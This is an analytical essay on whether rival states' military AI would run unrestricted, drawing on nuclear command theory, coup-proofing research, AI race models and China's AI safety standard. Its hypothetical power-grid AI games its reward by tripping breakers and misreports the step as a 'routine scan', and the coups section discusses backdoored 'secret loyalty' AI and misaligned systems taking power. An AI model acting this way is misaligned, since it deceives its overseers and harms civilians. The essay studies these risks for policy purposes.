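# Whether a Rival Power's Military and Intelligence AI Would Run Unrestricted

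## What it would mean for a rival's AI to run unrestricted

Armed forces and intelligence services use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort surveillance data, find weak points in computer networks, propose targets and, in some weapons, steer toward them. Governments can limit such systems, and in the United States arguments over the limits often focus on China and, less often, on Russia. Many people assume that a rival great power will field military AI with no limits, so that any limit on their own side is a handicap. Whether they are right depends on what "no limits" means, which they rarely spell out, and on how Chinese and Russian institutions work, much of which is hard to see from outside.

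American officials rely on the claim that a rival's AI would run unrestricted when they answer calls for restraint. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, a reprinted New York Times story, reports that by August 2026 more than 1,300 AI workers had called for the country to slow AI development, and that people inside the Trump administration, among others, replied, "What about China?" They feared losing a lead they put at roughly six months. In May, President Trump had dropped a draft order that would have made AI companies submit their models for a government safety review, after David Sacks, who had run the administration's AI policy, and others persuaded him that a 90-day review would give Chinese competitors an advantage. One former senior official said it would have been "unilateral disarmament" for the National Security Agency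 (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, to stop using Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

The Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Pentagon, issued an AI strategy on January 9. In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that commanders must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of ..." (quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*). Inkstick's commentary *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the memo treats procedural safeguards as liabilities.

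A limit is a handicap only against a rival who does not have a similar one. These officials' argument therefore depends on some version of the assumption that Chinese AI runs unrestricted, though they do not have to believe it is free of every limit. The argument's strength depends on which version they assume.

Writers on AI safety, the field concerned with preventing large-scale harm from advanced AI, come to the assumption by asking whether an AI with deliberate limits can defend people against an AI without them. *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a pessimistic answer. It argues that a defensive AI must be capable of doing all the damage a hostile AI could do from the same starting resources. One objection is that a defender may have much easier strategies than copying the attacker. In the post's comments, a supporter of the thesis replies that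 those strategies require the same kinds of skill.

Hacking gives the thesis some support. The NSA has used Mythos both to test the American military's own defenses and to look for weak points in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks, and both jobs take the same skill. It is less clear whether the thesis holds more widely. *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds that the balance varies by domain, favors several layers of imperfect defense, and concludes that the overall balance is uncertain even if researchers learn to make AI do what its users intend. Even if the thesis holds in every domain, it only concerns what a defensive AI must be *able* to do, and gives no reason to let that AI use those abilities against just anyone or act without asking.

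### Four meanings of "unrestricted"

Someone who calls a rival's AI unrestricted might mean that it is not aligned to its operator. An AI is *aligned to its operator* if it reliably does what the person or body directing it intends, whether or not the intention is good. A related property is *controllability*, the operator's ability to watch, stop, correct and withdraw the system. *Loss of control* occurs when an AI acts against its operator's wishes and the operator cannot readily stop it. To a commander, an AI that is misaligned or hard to control is defective equipment. A rival could gain from the defect only indirectly, by saving the time and money needed to fix it, which is the trade-off in Hegseth's memo.

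More often, people seem to mean *permitted actions*, the uses of AI that a state allows by law, contract, doctrine or order. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* reported in February 2026 that the Pentagon wants its suppliers to accept "all lawful use" of their models. The Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over two uses that the company wanted to rule out. Developers also build such limits into their products by training models to refuse some requests or by screening users' requests.

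*Capability restriction* means deliberately leaving an AI without some ability or knowledge, such as skill at hacking or deception. It differs from refusal, since a model that refuses to hack may still be very good at it. When British and American government testers compared models' hacking skills in July 2026, they switched off the safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability.

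The remaining sense concerns *human sign-off*, a rule that a person must approve an action before the system takes it. This rule does not specify which actions the person may approve, so an officer with very wide permissions can approve nearly anything.

American policy already separates whether an AI system obeys from what it may lawfully do. In June 2026 Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. As Nguyen and Horowitz explain in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, it requires AI that performs reliably, holds up beyond expected conditions, can be steered to the commander's intent and stays controllable when it drifts. These requirements all concern obedience. Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, argues that the memo does not settle who decides what the AI may lawfully do. A government, whether in Washington or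 Beijing, can therefore want a very obedient AI and very wide permissions for it without contradiction.

### One system, two sets of problems

Chinese hackers have already broken into American power grids, water systems and communications networks in the campaigns known as Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. Suppose a state builds an AI to look for flaws in foreign power grids. It reads technical manuals, probes the computers that open and close circuit breakers, and keeps a list of ways to break in.

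In one version, the system does exactly what its operators ask. They order it to map a neighbor's power grid, hide its access and switch nothing off, and it complies. It logs each step truthfully and leaves a network when told to. Their government allows it to enter any civilian grid in any country in peacetime, including the lines that feed hospitals, and lets the operators order a blackout whenever they choose. Nobody has to approve the individual steps. This system is controllable and aligned to its operators, and its range of permitted actions is about as wide as it could be.

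Suppose a state with strict rules gives its system the same job. The system may look only at substations that supply military bases, may never send a command to grid equipment, and must wait for an officer's approval before it enters a network. In training, its developers rewarded it for confirmed flaws, and the surest way to confirm a flaw is to exploit it, so the system sometimes trips a breaker. Its request to the officer describes this step as a routine scan. The officer approves it, and a town that nobody meant to target loses power even though every rule is in force.

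The state with the obedient system has the advantage here because its system has broad permissions and works reliably. The state with the rulebook would gain little by dropping it, because its system would still trip breakers, reveal its own access and perhaps start a crisis. If officers had to approve each step the obedient system took and always did, it would work more slowly but go after the same targets. Removing its ability to turn a flaw into a working attack would limit it more, because an order could not immediately restore that ability.

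A rival's unrestricted AI is not by itself a reason for a country to give its own AI the same permissions. To protect its power grid, the country needs an AI that is capable enough to find the grid's flaws and has access to the country's own networks. That AI would need permission to break into foreign grids only if the threat of retaliation is what deters the rival from attacking. The threat may have that effect, but that claim needs its own evidence.

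### Whose AI is in question

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, answers to the Communist Party and not to the government ministries. It uses the term "intelligentization" for building AI into weapons, intelligence and command. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a study for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, notes that the PLA hopes AI will shorten the time its commanders need to reach decisions, which could matter greatly in a war over Taiwan.

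Xi Jinping, the party's leader, chairs the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the PLA. Senior appointments and major operational orders go through the commission, so it would have to at least tolerate any rule on what the PLA may do with AI.

The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, spies abroad, hunts foreign spies at home and guards against political threats to the party. It is outside the PLA's chain of command, so the limits on its AI may differ from those on the military's.

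Russia's president commands the armed forces as supreme commander-in-chief, through the Defense Ministry and the General Staff, which has an intelligence service, the GRU. Unlike the PLA, Russian forces have gained combat experience with increasingly autonomous drones in the war in Ukraine, which Russia invaded on a full scale in February 2022.

### What outsiders can observe

Doctrine is the easiest evidence to find, because Chinese officers and military academics publish a good deal about how they would like to fight. Remler recounts, for example, that in 2023 Chinese military commentators warned that Western AI systems could subtly influence their users because of the values in their training data. Such writing is good evidence of what officers worry about and want, but weak evidence of what units have in service. Procurement notices are closer to practice, though they show only what the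 military wants to buy, not whether it has a working system.

Outsiders can also test the models that Chinese companies release to the public. The most detailed recent example is *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American government institutes for testing AI. The testers gave Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and had it try to build working attacks. It scored 32%, ahead of the 24% scored by GLM-5.2, previously the best at hacking among open-weight models, whose trained parameters anybody can download, run and modify. But Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which the attacker can run any program on the target, while the best American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In a 32-step attack on a simulated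 company network with no human defender, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

That last finding shows only what Moonshot lets the public do, and a military user would not have to keep the public settings. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, says that anyone can strip the safeguards from the newest model made by Zhipu, the company behind GLM-5.2, for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. A public model's refusals are therefore almost no evidence of what the PLA's copy would refuse. The capability scores are more useful, because any unit that downloads the model has at least that much skill. But even on capability, a public model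 may be a poor stand-in for a military one. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, reports in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen have documented state use, whereas Moonshot's ties to the state are indirect.

Exposed operations show AI in actual use, but they are a skewed sample because outsiders learn only of the ones that somebody caught and chose to publicize. Even then, it may be unclear who ran them. In late September and early October 2026, intruders breached several of South Korea's largest banks, and the House committees cite public reports that the attacker used a Chinese-made hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. Anyone can download both kinds of software, so the software's origin does not identify the attacker.

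Much of what the assumption is about stays secret, including the orders that units receive, the models on classified networks, the results of the military's own tests, and whether an officer must approve a given step. American officials know more than they publish. The House report has one annex on Zhipu and the PLA's Cyberspace Force and another that is classified. A lack of public information is therefore poor evidence in either direction. If no Chinese rule on sign-off has come to light, there may be no rule, or it may be in a document that no outsider has seen.

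### How far Chinese models trail

The capability gap is the part that outsiders can measure best. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public American models, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). The paper takes a model's score on an index that combines many tests and finds when a public proprietary model first reached it. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. By December 3, the leader was Claude Fable 5.2, with a score of 368. The comparison excludes models that laboratories have not released, so American companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

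Other measures give longer gaps, and most of them are older. On the research group Epoch AI's index, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to about the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. The American testing institute's spring evaluation, CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. The British institute found leading open models four to seven months behind at hacking, down from six to ten through most of 2025, according to results quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*. The task matters as much as the date. When Kimi K3 came out in July, it beat the top American models in front-end coding tests, which prompted the Axios headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, the joint British and American test put it well below those models at hacking.

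The House committees conclude that nobody can still assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity. Their main example is an American developer's report in September that Zhipu's newest model could build complete attacks about as well as an early version of Mythos, which its maker had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That gap is close to six months, but now anyone could download a model with this skill. Remler would rather judge Chinese systems by what they can do in absolute terms, and he is surely right about the power-grid example, because an AI that can get into an old, badly defended grid endangers it even if the United States has a better AI.

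A three-month American pause would not necessarily let China close a three-month gap. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask what the gap would look like if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and above all distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic has attributed at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models to four Chinese firms, a count that outsiders have not verified. The more Chinese capability depends on the United States, the more an American slowdown would slow Chinese laboratories too. There is no good public estimate of how large that dependence is, and the SCSP report cautions that test scores cannot separate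 Chinese engineering from copying.

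## Why governments want military AI they can control, and how rivalry weakens that wish

Test scores measure what Chinese models can do, but not how tightly Chinese leaders would want to control a military version. Those leaders have selfish reasons to want tight control, since even a commander with no scruples would consider a system that disobeys defective. Horowitz (2026), a political scientist who directed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, observes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that militaries like full control over their weapons, especially those that can cause mass destruction.

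### Always and never

Nuclear planners have thought hardest about this. Peter Feaver, an American political scientist, called their difficulty the always/never problem. Leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when ordered, even after a surprise attack, and never to go off by accident or without authorization. Steps that help with one demand often hurt the other. A launch code that stops a rogue colonel also stops a loyal one who has lost contact with the capital. Feaver and Geers (2017), in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, add a third demand, that civilians control nuclear weapons much more closely than ordinary ones, and call the result a trilemma.

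Feaver distinguished two ways of settling the conflict. Under *assertive* command, political leaders keep the ability to launch to themselves, for instance by holding the codes or storing warheads apart from missiles, as Soviet leaders long did with many of theirs. They accept some risk that the weapons will fail in a war. Under *delegative* command, they give officers in the field the ability to launch and accept a greater risk that somebody will do so without permission.

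The United States, despite its firm tradition of civilian control, delegated considerable authority over nuclear weapons to its military. In 1957 President Eisenhower authorized the armed forces to use them when there was no time to get a decision from the president. From his presidency to Gerald Ford's in the 1970s, up to seven senior commanders had the authority to launch. General Curtis LeMay told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw Soviet planes massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. Feaver and Geers also describe a standing plan for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing. Lyndon Johnson's advisers proposed changing that plan in 1968.

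They point out that an officer with this kind of authority must have everything needed to issue a valid order. People further down the chain therefore cannot tell an authorized launch from an unauthorized one and must rely on the officer's integrity.

Narang, in *A New Framework for Thinking about Regional NC3*, objects that the two types leave out timing. At some point, every state's leadership stops being the only one able to launch, and it may keep tight control in peacetime but delegate as a crisis worsens. Arceneaux (2021), in *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*, attributes the differences between states to whether they face a superior adversary, whether their leaders fear threats at home and how independent their military is. China has a reason to delegate early because its adversary is stronger, but its leader is wary of his own officers, which is a reason not to. In *Nuclear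 Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (2023), Arceneaux argues that early delegation can lead to nuclear use even if neither side has crossed an established red line.

Giving an AI authority to act is also delegation. If a missile-defense system may fire only after an officer approves, the command is assertive. If it may fire by itself when there is no time to ask, a program replaces the trusted officer, and integrity depends on engineering. The program has to keep to its terms in conditions that its developers never tested. Feaver and Geers see the same pull toward delegation in cyber defense, where attacks are fast and unexpected and only specialists can answer them. They find the case for delegating nuclear use stronger for defensive weapons, which have little time to act and may do less harm if misused. If that reasoning carries over to AI, even a very cautious government will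 probably let AI defend ships and networks without asking long before it lets AI start an attack.

By the "always" half of the problem, a model that refuses an order on moral grounds has failed to work when its operator wanted it to. A government that takes always/never seriously will therefore want to remove the refusals that a commercial developer trained into the model, or at least to decide for itself which ones stay. Its wish for control thus tends to widen what the AI will do.

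All of this is deduction. Feaver deduced his scheme in a 1992 article, *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations*, because reliable data on new nuclear states' command systems were scarce. People who study Chinese military AI face a similar shortage of data.

### Rulers who fear their own officers

An authoritarian ruler has another reason to care about who can give orders, since the officers who defend him can also remove him. Political scientists call precautions against this coup-proofing, and James Quinlivan described them in 1999 using the examples of Iraq, Syria and Saudi Arabia. Rulers there gave sensitive posts to relatives and members of trusted communities, built a second armed force to balance the regular army, and had several security agencies watch the officers and one another.

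Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015) examines how such precautions affect an army's performance in battle. A ruler who promotes officers for loyalty, limits realistic training and discourages units from talking to each other gets an army that is less likely to overthrow him but fights worse. Talmadge finds that rulers relax these practices when they worry more about a foreign enemy than about their own generals, as Saddam Hussein did late in Iraq's war with Iran.

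Horowitz thinks rulers who distrust their generals may embrace AI because of that distrust, though one might expect them to distrust autonomous weapons too. To use a fighter squadron, a ruler has to give armed aircraft to pilots who could turn on him. A drone squadron needs fewer people, and he can choose them for their loyalty and seat them in a command post he controls. He would then have less need for rival armies that check each other. Horowitz thinks Leninist states such as China are especially open to this reasoning because they tend not to build rival armies. Xi Jinping has purged much of the PLA's high command and clearly does not take his officers' loyalty for granted.

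Horowitz extends the argument to nuclear forces. An autocrat may worry that soldiers who secretly oppose him will disobey an order to launch, and algorithms would reduce the number of people he needs to carry it out. He might therefore accept dangerous uses of AI that a more secure leader would reject.

Roff had made a similar argument about domestic repression in *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (Duck of Minerva, 2016). Rulers have always had to pay the people who use violence for them and keep them satisfied. A ruler with autonomous weapons could stop paying them and stop fearing their discontent. A reader's comment below the article describes a nearer-term version, in which unarmed operators control riot-control robots remotely from a few buildings. Everything the operators do is recorded digitally, and a few armed loyalists guard them.

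I would put less weight on these arguments than on the older research about coup-proofing, because that research draws on real armies at war, while Horowitz and Roff are predicting what rulers would find attractive. A machine that never mutinies also leaves the ruler with a problem, because it obeys whoever has the controls. Soldiers may hesitate or go home if their general orders them to march on the capital, but drones perfectly aligned to their operator will not, so alignment makes a coup easier if the operator is the general.

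Such a ruler needs the system to have the right *loyalty*, meaning that it serves him when the orders of a commander, a party, a leader or a supplier conflict. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organization Forethought, treat loyalty as a danger in itself. The report considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. Their summary, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum as *AI-enabled coups*, notes that even dictators today rely on others, such as soldiers and civil servants, to stay in power. If AI can do those people's work, the ruler no longer needs their consent. The summary names heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects as the most likely plotters, and holds that they could succeed even in an established democracy.

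The report distinguishes two ways an AI's loyalty could go wrong. With a *singular* loyalty, the AI openly serves one person at the head of an institution. With a *secret* loyalty, it appears to serve the institution but actually serves someone else. For example, an engineer at a supplier might train a targeting system that passes every test but obeys the engineer's patron when given a private signal. The report also warns about a small group having sole access to AI powerful enough for a coup. A dictator would welcome an AI with singular loyalty to him but fear one with a secret loyalty to anyone else, so he has good reason to inspect his suppliers' models closely.

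An AI that obeys only one man is under control, but that control doesn't limit what he can order it to do. A safety engineer could find little wrong with drones that obey only the president, report accurately and stop when he tells them to. But the president can order them to fire on a crowd, and there is no longer a lieutenant who might refuse. A human chain of command is a weak restraint on a ruler, and these drones remove it.

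Fear of a coup can make a ruler want control very much, but it may also make the AI itself harder to control. In *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong discussion of the Forethought report, one commenter argues that people who seize power with AI would make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power for themselves. The plotters have to trust the AI to do the job and cannot easily use other people to keep it in check. The same goes for a ruler who replaces doubtful officers with machines, since some of those officers would have noticed when a machine misbehaved.

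### The race to the precipice

Rivalry with another state gives a government reasons to accept less control. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of how this happens. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so any increase in safety lowers a team's score by the same amount. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Nothing happens to the losers' AI.

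Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, even their own, and that all *n* teams have settled on the same safety level. One team considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. This raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing, because the AI works with probability *s* either way and the team gains *e* from being the one that owns it. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by *ε*, but only if the team wins, which happens one time in *n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

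*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, and therefore *s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

Two bitter enemies (*e* = 1, *n* = 2) with *μ* = 1 reach a safety level of one half. If their enmity falls by half, they take every precaution. If instead three more bitter enemies join the race, safety falls to one fifth. Safety rises with a larger *μ*, which means that skill matters more relative to corner-cutting.

When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level, *s*, depends on the size of its lead, *Δ*. The second-place team could overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*, which would be worth about *s* − *Δ* to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The second team holds back as long as *s* is no higher than *Δ*/*e*, so the leader chooses that level. When the teams are bitter enemies and the lead is narrow, that level is close to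 zero.

In the remaining version, teams know their own capability and nobody else's. There the weaker teams take the greater risks, since they have little hope of winning otherwise. Putting a few values into the paper's formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
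| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The percentages describe the model and are not forecasts. Oddly, ignorance is always safest in the model, because a weak team does not know it is weak and a leader does not know that anyone is close behind. That is uncomfortable, since anyone can look up a ranking that puts the best open Chinese model three months behind the best public American one.

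Secrecy doesn't necessarily make a real race safe. Armstrong and colleagues warn that it can get in the way of building trust. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes their results, reporting that hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain a moderate pace. This is compatible with the older model's result, because in that model nobody can make a deal, so knowledge only helps a team calculate how much safety to give up. Rivals trying to hold each other to a slower pace need to see what the others are doing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing itself tends to produce secrecy, which makes the risks harder to debate in public.

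The model treats the teams alike, so it gives no reason to think that Beijing's politics would make it more reckless than Washington. It does give reason to worry about whichever side is behind, and some experimental evidence agrees. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a race in which the unsafe option offered speed and a chance to catch up. Players who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose it, and players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. A game is very different from military planning, but the experiment is at least evidence about behavior, and it suggests that the trailing side, currently China, is more likely to cut corners.

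I am less sure about the assumption the whole model depends on, that safety can only slow a team down. This is clearly right for some precautions. Testing takes months, and waiting for an officer to approve each shot takes seconds that a missile defense may not have. But precautions that make a system obey also make it fight better, because a drone that attacks its own side loses battles. The model also has a single finish line, whereas armed forces adopt AI gradually and can learn from failures along the way.

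Later models differ on how much the danger itself restrains racers. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a high enough risk rules out perpetual racing. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the players race however large the catastrophe would be. The paper attributes the loss of safeguards to states' belief that coming second would be infinitely bad. If states do believe this, no finite danger can outweigh the harm of losing. So the difference between the models depends largely on how bad a government believes defeat would be.

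### A worked example

Some invented numbers make this easier to see. A state that keeps full control of its military AI wins a war half the time, and runs a 1% risk of losing control of the AI. If it relaxes control, by skipping tests and letting the AI act without sign-off, it wins 60% of the time and the risk rises to 10%. Victory is worth 1, loss of control is worth 0 and defeat is worth *x*, which is somewhere in between. Assume that the AI can get out of control whether its owner is winning or losing. The expected values are then:

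Full control: 0.99 × (0.5 + 0.5*x*) = 0.495 + 0.495*x*

Relaxed control: 0.90 × (0.6 + 0.4*x*) = 0.540 + 0.360*x*

Full control is better only if 0.135*x* is more than 0.045, which means *x* must exceed 1/3. A government that thinks defeat is half as good as victory therefore keeps full control, while one that thinks defeat is nearly as bad as an AI disaster relaxes control, knowing that the risk is ten times as high.

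*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, which would give a threshold of 0.45. Relaxing is more attractive under that assumption because a state that loses the war escapes the risk. The assumption used here fits a war better, since both sides would already have deployed their systems.

Small changes in the numbers matter a lot. If relaxing control raises the risk to only 5%, the threshold rises to about 0.65. If relaxing control raises the chance of victory to less than 55%, full control is better even when defeat is worth nothing. Nobody knows the true figures for any military system, and an official who wants to go faster can easily pick figures that support him.

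The rival also gets to choose. Suppose that both states face these odds, that they are evenly matched when they make the same choice, and that either side's loss of control is a disaster for both. If defeat is worth 0.2, one state's expected values are:

| | Rival keeps full control | Rival relaxes control |
|---|---|---|
| Keep full control | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Relax control | 0.61 | 0.49 |

Relaxing is the better choice whatever the rival does, but each side gets 0.49 if both relax and 0.59 if neither does. This is a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the race to human-level AI in the same form in order to criticize it. It argues that governments overestimate what they would win, and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race too. If governments do overestimate the prize, *x* is closer to 1 than they think, and the dilemma may disappear.

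The example also shows that assuming an unrestricted rival may do little to settle whether a state should relax control. Whatever its rival does, a state does better to relax if *x* is below 1/3 and to keep control if *x* is above 3/8. The right choice depends on the rival's only in the narrow range between those values. Other numbers would widen that range, but to justify looser control, an official has to show that defeat would be terrible and that looser control would do much to prevent it, not just that China's control is loose.

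The calculation leaves out peacetime, where most military AI will spend most of its time. AI can get out of control then too, and relaxing control brings no victory in battle to offset that risk. If the chance of war is one in ten and peace is as good as victory, full control has an expected value of 0.94 and relaxed control 0.86, even if defeat is worth nothing. This suggests that rivalry should weaken control mainly when leaders think war is close, which is also when they have the least time for testing.

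The result also depends on whose *x* is used. A dictator who expects defeat to cost him his office or his life may set it near zero, although most of his people would much prefer losing a limited war to an AI disaster. "Loss of control" also covers everything from a stray drone to a nuclear launch, so no single value can represent it.

A government might give up some control on purpose. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. One old way to make a threat believable is to leave oneself unable to take it back, and a leader who wants to do that could use a system he cannot recall.

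These calculations explain why a government might skip a test or drop a sign-off rule, but they don't include which actions its AI is permitted to take. Whether to let the AI attack hospitals is a separate choice, and a state could lose the race without ever allowing that.

### Sharing locks with a rival

If a rival's loss of control would be a disaster for everyone, helping the rival keep control may be in a country's own interest. American officials reasoned this way about nuclear weapons in the early 1960s, when the United States was fitting some of its warheads with permissive action links, locks that keep a weapon from working until someone enters the right code. They told the Soviet Union about the idea because a Soviet warhead in the wrong hands threatened American cities too.

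Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies technology and great powers, examined this and later cases in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). Washington described the locks to Moscow in the 1960s but declined to share them with Beijing in the 1990s, when Chinese specialists showed interest. Ding explains these choices by the complexity of the technology. A rival can copy a simple safeguard once it knows the general idea. A complicated one depends on practical knowledge that engineers rarely write down, so specialists from both countries have to work together and trust each other enough to do so without giving away secrets. American specialists did exchange nuclear security techniques with China from 1994 to 1999 and with Russia from 1994 to 2005.

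A warhead lock is easy to offer to an authoritarian government. It gives leaders in the capital the final decision on using the weapon and makes a disloyal officer less dangerous, so a ruler who fears a coup has his own reasons to want one. It also doesn't make the bomb more powerful or the missile more accurate.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws the comparison with AI directly, because unsafe AI concerns the United States wherever it is built. Horowitz would like a modern equivalent of the lock that improves safety without improving capability, but admits that it is unclear how this could work technically. Much of what makes a model controllable also makes it more useful, since a model that follows instructions reliably is a better assistant and a better weapon. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*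 (2025) examines the danger that cooperation on safety could make a rival's AI more capable, along with the dangers that it could reveal sensitive information and give a partner opportunities to do harm. These worries are more serious now that American companies accuse Chinese ones of copying their models on a large scale.

By Ding's reasoning, the best candidates are ideas simple enough to pass on in conversation, such as how a type of system failed or a rule that a person must approve a nuclear launch. Horowitz suggests an agreement on autonomous incidents, modeled on the American-Soviet agreement that made accidents between warships less likely to escalate. In peacetime, each side would tell the other about the autonomous systems it has deployed, so that a malfunction would look less like an attack. The American and Chinese governments can discuss such measures in their renewed official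 dialogue on AI. According to a commentary on the dialogue published by Tsinghua CISS, a center for security studies in Beijing, the two countries are beginning to agree that safety and security matter.

Even a perfect AI equivalent of the warhead lock would not change what a rival allows its AI to do. The lock prevents only launches that the leader has not ordered. An AI equivalent could also lead to wider use, because commanders hold back systems they do not trust. If American methods made the PLA's AI reliably obedient, the PLA would probably field more of it.

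## China's civilian AI rules and where they stop

China already has many rules for AI, which conflicts with the idea that Chinese AI runs without limits. A company offering a chatbot to the Chinese public must filter its training data, test the model's answers and register the product with the state. Whether these rules restrain the PLA or the Ministry of State Security depends on what the rules require and whom they cover.

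### How a public chatbot gets approved

The main regulation is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, a binding set of rules that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's most powerful internet regulator, issued with several ministries in July 2023. Remler notes that this regulation and a 2022 one on recommendation algorithms require AI systems to "reflect socialist core values" and refuse to generate content that "subverts state power." The authorities also get access to a model's training data and parameters. The CAC keeps a central registry of publicly available AI products, and developers must submit documentation and pass a security assessment to register a product.

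The details of the assessment are in the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect in November 2025. Some of the companies it covers, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud, helped draft it, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. The standard is formally only recommended, but according to the website Tech Jack Solutions, recommended standards become obligatory in practice when the CAC relies on them, and the drafters wrote this one to support registration.

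A developer starts with the training data. Before collecting text or images from a source, it checks a random sample, and if more than 5% of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy," it may not use the source. It checks again after collecting, then filters whatever is left. During training, it has to treat the safety of the model's answers as one of the main measures of their quality. It also builds three banks of test questions: at least 2,000 to see what the model writes, at least 500 that the model must refuse and at least 500 that it must not refuse. It has to update them every month. Assessors then draw samples and apply these pass marks:

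| What assessors check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or video | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers, by hand and again by software | 1,000 questions each time | At least 90% free of every listed risk |
| Questions the model must refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
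| Questions the model must answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values," among them inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, separatism, terrorism and pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Five are commercial, such as leaking trade secrets, and seven are harms to other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two, inaccurate and useless answers, mainly concern services with higher safety needs, such as medical information and automatic control. The main question bank must have at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks involving socialist values or discrimination, and at least 20 for each of the others.

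Developers cannot pass by making a model refuse anything sensitive, because it must answer some questions about China's political system, ethnic groups, history and heroic martyrs. A list of banned words is therefore not enough, and the model has to discuss Chinese politics in acceptable terms.

These rules are demanding but leave gaps. A model can give a bad answer one time in ten and still pass, although the company must also screen what users type. Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology write in a note to their English version of the standard that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter parts are when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and revise their models so quickly.

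The 31 risks do not include a model that stops obeying its operator. The closest requirement is that developers improve how well answers match what the user intended. It has no pass mark, and assessors check only that the developer has taken some technical measures. Developers must also check regularly for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model behave differently, but assessors review plans and records rather than testing the model themselves.

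### Loss of control, mostly in documents that advise

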